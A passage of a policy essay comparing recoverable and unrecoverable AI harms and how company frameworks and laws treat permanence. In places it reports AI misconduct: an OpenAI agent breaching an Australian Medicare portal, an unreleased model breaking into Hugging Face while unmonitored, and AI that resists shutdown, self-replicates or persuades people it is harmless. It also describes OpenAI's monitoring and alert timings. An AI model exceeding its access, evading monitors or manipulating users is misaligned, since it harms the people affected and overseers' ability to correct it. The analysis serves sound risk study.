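Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but the harm it causes may not be. LLaMA's leak did no lasting damage that anyone has identified, and better models soon replaced it. The danger depends largely on whether people can protect what the model could attack. A published model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less useful to criminals as programmers, who can use the same model, find and fix those flaws. Knowledge of how to make a dangerous germ would not lose its value that way, because nobody can quickly make everyone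 resistant to it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience over limits on release is therefore stronger for software than for biology. A company that withholds a model's weights because of a biological danger might gain only a few months before someone else publishes a similar model, but those months could still be valuable if governments used them to stockpile vaccines or improve screening.

### Entrenched rule by a small group

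A country can recover from a dictatorship when the ruler dies or loses support. Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after the death of Francisco Franco, who had ruled for 36 years. But one family has ruled North Korea since 1948, so recovery can take longer than a lifetime even without advanced AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier regimes, however cruel, still relied on people to work, fight and pay taxes, which gave those people some influence. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Oil states offer a partial test, since they too can function without much tax from ordinary people. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, authoritarian governments with plenty of oil have been less likely to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period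 and found no such effect. Oil states still need soldiers and police, so their record may understate how much AI would help a ruler.

Kasirzadeh describes how surveillance can escalate. Citizens resist it, the government responds with more, and people begin to censor themselves even when nobody is watching. If this happened in only one country, that country could still recover through foreign pressure, trade or refuge abroad. There has never been a worldwide regime, so any estimate of how long one would last is a guess.

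### Loss of human control over AI

People can recover from losing control of one AI system if they notice in time and can shut it off. A company can cancel the system's passwords, restore its data and warn others. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By contrast, people around the world knew about CrowdStrike's faulty update within hours. In three months, a system that could copy itself could spread widely.

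A lasting loss of control over AI is unrecoverable by definition, so the uncertainty is whether a loss of control would last. It might if the systems could prevent people from shutting them off or if, even without any resistance from the AI, a shutdown would also stop the hospitals, power plants and food deliveries that depended on it. The closest historical comparison is with the settlers who took Indigenous peoples' land and stayed, but settlers could change their minds, and their descendants sometimes did. This comparison is too loose to estimate a probability from, and the rest of the evidence comes from tests and theory.

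### Could smaller harms add up to an unrecoverable one?

These harms may build on one another. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly overpowers humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which lesser disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, false images and stories have made public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then AI-driven cyberattacks black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have survived the same blackouts without much lasting damage.

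Kasirzadeh discusses the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. That explains why a collapse could spread, but not why it would last. Rodriguez's reasons for expecting survivors to rebuild would still apply. Kasirzadeh's scenario makes a global catastrophe more believable, but it doesn't show that the catastrophe would be existential.

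Kulveit and colleagues give a better reason to think the harm could be permanent. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to workers for over a century. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, firms that kept humans in charge would lose to those that did not, and the winners could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. The further this went, the less able people would be to reverse it.

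They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Output could keep growing in both cases, so GDP would not serve as a warning. Lists of accidents would not either. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used a database of more than 1,200 AI incidents and notes that the database misses harms that don't occur as separate events, such as students learning less because they rely on AI.

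*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for early signs in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, examining cases where the AI might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The study connects this to the larger worry by imagining teams of people and AI that outcompete people working alone because they are faster, even though their work reflects human values less well. The low rate in today's conversations is mildly reassuring, but it does not measure the effects of that competition.

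The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that both accounts count only the effects that make matters worse. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that the scenarios show society sliding toward disaster almost without opposition, whereas people would notice what was happening, interpret it and fight back, as they have with earlier technologies. Some recent evidence supports him. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026).

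Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that companies' growing wealth would weaken the opposition. Britain's Industrial Revolution suggests that the outcome is not settled in advance. Allen estimates that workers' share of national income fell for decades, and then wages caught up. But employers still needed workers, who could strike, and AI might remove that bargaining power. Pensioners show that people can keep political influence without working, although they live in countries where most other adults work and pay taxes.

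Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself set off major social conflict before such AI exists. If he is right, a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely and a violent struggle over it is more likely. That struggle could end with people keeping control or with a small group seizing it.

The two accounts also differ on what would stop the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that when many systems together cause a loss of control, no single model is to blame, so managing the risk depends mostly on how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

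### How a partial harm can make a permanent one more likely

Each harm could also weaken a society's defenses against the others. A bust would probably bring forward the layoffs that Briggs expects, and both would increase government debt. A cyberattack could hurt banks. The OECD cites evidence that cyber incidents can lead depositors to withdraw their money and banks to lend less, though nobody knows whether AI incidents would do the same. People who had lost jobs, savings and trust in officials might then ignore health advice in a pandemic or support a leader who promised to impose order by any means.

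Even a small increase in the chance of permanent collapse would make a slump much worse. At a discount rate of 2 percent, losing all output forever is equivalent to losing 50 years of output, so adding 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of that loss is equivalent to losing a tenth of a year's output each year (0.002 × 50). A slump that cut output by 10 percent and raised the yearly risk by 0.2 points until it ended would therefore be twice as bad as the lost output alone. The 0.2 points are an assumption, and nobody has measured how much a slump raises this risk.

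Losses also add up if a bust, a wave of layoffs and a large cyberattack all come within two or three years. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes resilience as having fewer vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads, and preserving the capacity to adapt. Repeated shocks do the most damage to the capacity to adapt, because the same officials and engineers have to deal with every shock using the same budgets.

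A partial harm can also make a permanent one less likely. An investment bust would delay data centers, leaving less computing power to train stronger systems and giving safety researchers more time. A serious but limited accident might persuade governments to act. But a bust could also cut safety budgets and push struggling companies to take more risks, so the net effect could go either way.

### Could AI speed up recovery?

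The OECD estimates that AI could raise productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year if people use it more widely and intensively. At those rates, the extra growth would make up the 1.3 percent loss from Bloomberg's bust in about two to seven years, and a 10 percent loss from a banking crisis in about 18 to 53. But AI would probably have added that growth without the crisis too, so it would return output to its old peak sooner without closing the gap with the old trend.

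AI would close that gap only by helping with the repair. It could find and fix software flaws, as in the PHP case, or help researchers design vaccines sooner. It might also help survivors replace lost expertise, since learning to run a water plant is easier from a system that can explain it than from manuals. These gains are most likely where the repair depends mostly on information. Vaccines still need trials and factories, and AI could not have restarted most of the computers that CrowdStrike crashed, because somebody had to get to each one in person.

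Relying on AI for repairs is risky because a blackout or cyberattack could also disable the AI services. A power company that had let its experienced engineers go would then recover more slowly than one that had never used AI.

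## How do AI rules and proposals treat recoverable and unrecoverable harms?

Most rules for advanced AI identify the worst harms by deaths or dollar cost, and few account for how long a harm would last. An AI system that destroyed $2 billion of property in a cyberattack would meet the threshold in California's law even if the owners rebuilt everything within a year, but AI that gradually shut a generation out of skilled work would not, however much income people lost.

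### OpenAI's and Meta's test for permanence

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) contains the best-known test that considers whether harm is permanent. The framework described when the company would hold back a model, and covered only outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (not possible with existing tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable."

Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adopted a similar test and credited Meta's framework as a source. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A harm meets the last criterion if people feel it immediately or if it is inevitable because of "a lack of feasible measures to remediate."

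Because of the word "or," a sudden harm meets this criterion even if society could repair it completely.

| | Repair is feasible | Repair is not feasible |
|---|---|---|
| People feel the harm at once | Meets the criterion, like a cyberattack on computers that have backups | Meets it, like a pandemic that kills millions |
| The harm unfolds slowly | Does not meet it, like job losses that new work makes up for | Meets it, like a gradual but lasting loss of human control |

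Only harms that are both slow and repairable fail the test. Neither company sets a time limit for repair, so it is unclear how to classify harms that take decades to repair. India's income per person, for example, took 31 years to regain its 1929 peak. A government might call such a loss repairable, but most of the people who lived through it would not.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under these criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It included self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be irremediable. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, and OpenAI said it would halt development until it had specified those safeguards. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, which an earlier version of its framework included.

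Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the current version of its rules, keeps the four criteria and leaves harms that "unfold gradually or be partially remediable" to other company processes. It also adds loss of control, defined as a situation in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems and "cannot feasibly regain" it. Meta assumes that loss of control would eventually lead to a catastrophe and does not try to list the possible ones. A harm that develops slowly can therefore still count if people have permanently lost the means to correct it.

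Meta applies the criteria loosely in places. For example, it tracks large-scale scams, even though these can take months to unfold and banks or courts could often repay the victims. The criteria determine which risks Meta tracks, but not how strictly it acts on them. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce the model's critical risk. The current version of its policy allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels."

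In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the European Union's code for AI companies. Its definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold for "severe" harm is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. Permanence is not part of the new definition. The new framework also restores harmful manipulation as a category, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor for it after release.

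In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI still used its Preparedness Framework to rate Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together, but did not mention changing the five criteria.

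### What the laws count

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A hundred unrelated attacks that each caused $50 million in damage would not meet the $1 billion threshold, although together they would cause $5 billion in damage.

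New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments largely copied California's definitions. Neither state's definition depends on whether the harm can be repaired.

The EU's AI Act mentions permanence only for infrastructure. It defines an AI incident as "serious" if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. An AI-driven cyberattack that caused the same disruption as CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 could pass California's threshold if lost business counts as lost property, since the insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.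 The same attack probably would not count under the infrastructure part of the EU definition, because nearly all the computers were working again within a week.

The AI Act also sets its shortest reporting deadline for irreversible disruptions. Companies that provide high-risk systems have two days to report one, compared with ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. This requires the fastest reporting where speed matters most, but two days is rarely long enough to know whether a disruption is permanent. For example, the people who left Fukushima's towns in March 2011 did not know that most of them would never move back.

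How quickly a developer reports an incident can determine whether people recover from it. California's law gives developers 15 days after discovering most critical safety incidents to report them, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's law gives them 72 hours. If the number of copies of an escaped AI system doubled every day, one copy would become 8 after three days and about 33,000 after fifteen. A government might still be able to help shut them all down after three days, but probably not after fifteen. Neither deadline helps if the developer does not notice the escape.

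Of these texts, the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives recovery time the most explicit role. One feature that helps identify a systemic risk under the Code is that its effects "require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate" or are permanent. A harm that took forty years to repair would clearly qualify. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies that sign it have less paperwork than those that prove compliance in other ways.

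However, this is one of six "contributing" features, and the Code does not specify how much weight to give it. The essential features concern the model's advanced capabilities, its effect on the European market and how widely the harm could spread. Regardless of these features, companies must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, including those to economic security and those from concentration of power.

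Under the Code, a serious incident is "resolved" once the company has taken steps to repair the harm "if possible" and to reduce related risks. A company can therefore close a case even if the victims never recover. This definition may be sensible for managing reports, but a count of resolved incidents would not measure how many people recovered.

| Rule | Size of harm | Does permanence count? |
|---|---|---|
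| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, but a sudden harm also qualifies |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | No |
| Meta, current framework | "Large scale, devastating," with no figure | Yes, but a sudden harm also qualifies |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death is enough | Only for critical infrastructure |
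| Samwald and colleagues, EU Code | Significant effect on the European market | Yes, as one of six contributing features |
| California and New York | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | No |

### Does the test leave out slow harms?

Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* is that people might be unable to undo AI persuasion because the AI would have persuaded them not to. OpenAI's earlier framework had described a critical level at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could also convince its users, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was harmless. The harm would build up slowly, even though people could in theory reverse it at any time.

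OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level," and because persuasion does not meet its criteria. It did not say which criterion persuasion fails. Mowshowitz infers that it is the one about instantaneous or irremediable harm, but OpenAI also referred to its definition of severe harm, so the reason could be the size of the damage.

If Mowshowitz is right about what persuasion could do, the wording of the test does not exclude that harm. A population that no longer wants to correct a harm has no feasible way to remedy it, so the harm is irremediable. Meta already reasons this way about loss of control. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how persuasive AI will become. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that short conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they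 held by about 20 percent, and that the effect lasted at least two months. So AI can change minds lastingly, but it can also correct false beliefs, as long as people are still willing to talk to a system that disagrees with them.

Mowshowitz accepts part of the reasoning behind the test. He thinks being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that some risks need special measures partly because their effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. After a sudden attack with an engineered disease, it is too late to design safeguards. Meta's 2025 framework added that a short list keeps a company from spreading its effort across many theoretical risks.

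It is also easier for a company to stop its model from explaining how to make a weapon than to repair a labor market. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) puts workforce transition, AI literacy and deepfakes under "AI resilience," separate from the safety of its most advanced models. Dividing the work this way makes sense only if someone else takes responsibility for the slow harms.

Past recoveries give less support to the "instantaneous" half of the test. Hiroshima lost most of its buildings in a moment and still recovered, while many workers who slowly lost out to Chinese imports had not caught up by 2019. Slow harms give governments time to respond, but government payments offset little of the losses in places exposed to those imports. Even a repairable harm may last for decades if nobody pays to repair it.

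### Sorting harms by how to deal with them

A 2026 proposal called the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline would make the permanence of harm central to AI rules. It is based on the observation that, under most regulation, authorities investigate after a product causes harm, and then a court or agency imposes penalties or corrections. This approach works only if a correction can restore what the harm destroyed.

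A harm crosses the baseline if nobody can restore the affected system to the way it worked before, the harm damages trust or institutions across many decisions, and it spreads faster than anyone can contain it. The proposal then assigns each harm to one of four tracks.

| Kind of harm | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repairable | Ordinary product safety rules | A faulty tool that its maker can fix |
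| Irreversible but local | Strict liability, so the victim need not prove negligence | One person's reputation ruined by an invented accusation |
| Irreversible and systemic | Limits built into the system before release | False claims that spread until people stop trusting public information |
| Caused by AI working as intended | Economic policy | Clerical workers replaced by automation |

The fourth track is the most useful because product safety rules can't help a typist who loses her job to software that works as intended. She needs income or another job, and a labor ministry can do more about that than an AI regulator.

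The baseline treats a harm as irreversible if nobody can repair it within a "policy-relevant" period, so the classification depends heavily on how long that period is. Regulators would call more than half of the banking crises Reinhart and Rogoff studied irreversible under a five-year limit, but almost none under a twenty-year limit.

The other problem is that a harm must meet all three conditions. A deadly engineered virus would be irreversible for its victims and would spread quickly, but it might not damage trust in institutions. Trust may even grow if a government handles the outbreak well. Taken literally, the baseline could set stricter preventive rules for a false rumor than for a pandemic. The proposal includes a scoring guide to help evaluators classify harms consistently, but the guide can't fix this unless it counts mass death as damage to trust.

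### Resilience or prevention first?

Kapoor and Narayanan would focus mostly on resilience. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues made a related argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Building a system with any given capability gets cheaper over time, so a limit that has to bind only a few companies today would later have to bind hundreds of developers. Bernardi and colleagues would use the time before then to help society avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. For faked election videos, that could mean criminal penalties, labels that show where a video came from, and rules for rerunning a vote.

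Bostrom and Ord would put preventing unrecoverable harm first, because a society that no longer exists can't recover. Sunstein's precautionary principle would support spending on prevention even when regulators don't know how likely such a harm is.

Past crises support relying on resilience when the damage is limited. After financial crises, countries with room to cut interest rates and borrow lost much less output than countries without it, though some of that gap may have other causes. Resilience would be a much weaker defense against a worldwide catastrophe or an AI system that kept working to prevent recovery.

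Prevention can also fail. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A society that relied only on AI companies to prevent harm would have been unprepared for their mistakes.

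The choice between preparing for recoverable shocks and preventing unrecoverable ones can depend on the discount rate. Suppose a country has an even chance of a shock that cuts output by 10 percent, and the loss has a half-life of ten years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, preparation that cut the half-life to five years would save about 0.24 years of output on average. To save as much, a prevention program would have to reduce the chance of losing all output forever by about 0.5 percentage points. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, a reduction of about 0.035 points would match the savings from preparation.

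Shulman and Thornley's estimate for their own measures, at least 0.1 points, lies between those two figures. If both programs cost the same, the higher rate would favor resilience and the lower rate would favor prevention. The calculation leaves out deaths and assumes that preparation would halve the recovery time, which nobody has shown. The 0.1-point estimate also includes catastrophes that some people would survive. Still, the calculation shows why the record of recoveries alone can't settle the argument.

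Some measures serve both goals. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI extended monitoring to all training that uses reinforcement learning and tools on its more capable models. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This gives people a chance to stop a model before the harm becomes permanent, though it may not prevent the first bad action. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The two sides disagree more about limits on publishing model weights.

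### Help for people and places that recover slowly

Few AI safety rules address job loss or a financial bust, so help has to come from economic policy. The best evidence on helping displaced workers concerns wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job. The American version, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, covered people aged 50 and over whose new jobs paid no more than $50,000. It paid half of the lost wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A worker whose salary fell from $50,000 to $38,000 would get $500 a month and reach the limit after 20 months.

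Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify for the insurance with workers slightly too young. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so the comparison is good evidence that the insurance caused any differences in their outcomes. In the first two years, those who qualified were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, mainly because they returned to work sooner. The economists concluded that the program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits.

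This is a strong result for a cheap program, but it closes only part of the gap. The payments stop after two years, while workers displaced by technology still trail other workers after ten. Younger workers could not join, and nobody knows whether they would respond in the same way. Wage insurance also depends on there being another job to take, so it would do little for people whose occupation was disappearing along with the jobs they would otherwise move into.

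Joanne Hsu, David Matsa and Brian Melzer estimated that extended unemployment benefits prevented about 1.3 million foreclosures during the Great Recession by helping people without jobs keep up their mortgage payments. Preventing foreclosures also protects banks and neighbors' house prices, so these benefits may keep a wave of layoffs from turning into a banking crisis.

Unconditional cash helps people pay their bills but does not seem to rebuild careers. A large American experiment that began in 2020 gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that people who got the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours less a week, earned about $1,500 less a year, not counting the payments, and did not find better jobs. They were still far better off while the money lasted. Most had not just lost a job to technology,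 so displaced workers might respond differently.

Subsidies that let firms keep staff on shorter hours suit a temporary slump better than lasting automation. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that such subsidies saved jobs in Italy after 2008, but the gains disappeared when the payments ended. If AI has permanently replaced a job, subsidizing it mostly delays the worker's search for a new one.

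Like resilience against cyberattacks, financial buffers reduce the damage even when they can't prevent the shock. Òscar Jordà and colleagues studied 17 rich countries since 1870 and found that financial crises were no less likely when banks had more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. But economies with better-capitalized banks recovered faster, because lending resumed sooner. Bank capital might help less after an AI bust, since some of the debt behind data centers comes from investment funds and other lenders outside the banks.

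In April 2026 OpenAI proposed that the government automatically expand unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash aid when measures of displacement crossed a set level, then phase out the extra help as conditions improved. The aid would not have to wait for a new law during a slump, so it could reach people before they lost their homes.

The choice of trigger would decide who got help. Chinese imports eliminated about 0.2 percent of American jobs a year between 2000 and 2007, too few to stand out in national figures, but the losses devastated places like Hickory. A local trigger would have detected them. But if help had ended when the total number of local jobs recovered, it would have stopped in 2013, while many former factory workers were still earning less than similar workers elsewhere. A trigger based on layoffs would also miss young people whom employers never hired. In November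 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI, but a government would also need to track hiring by age and occupation to detect the shortfall of young workers that the Stanford researchers found in AI-exposed jobs.
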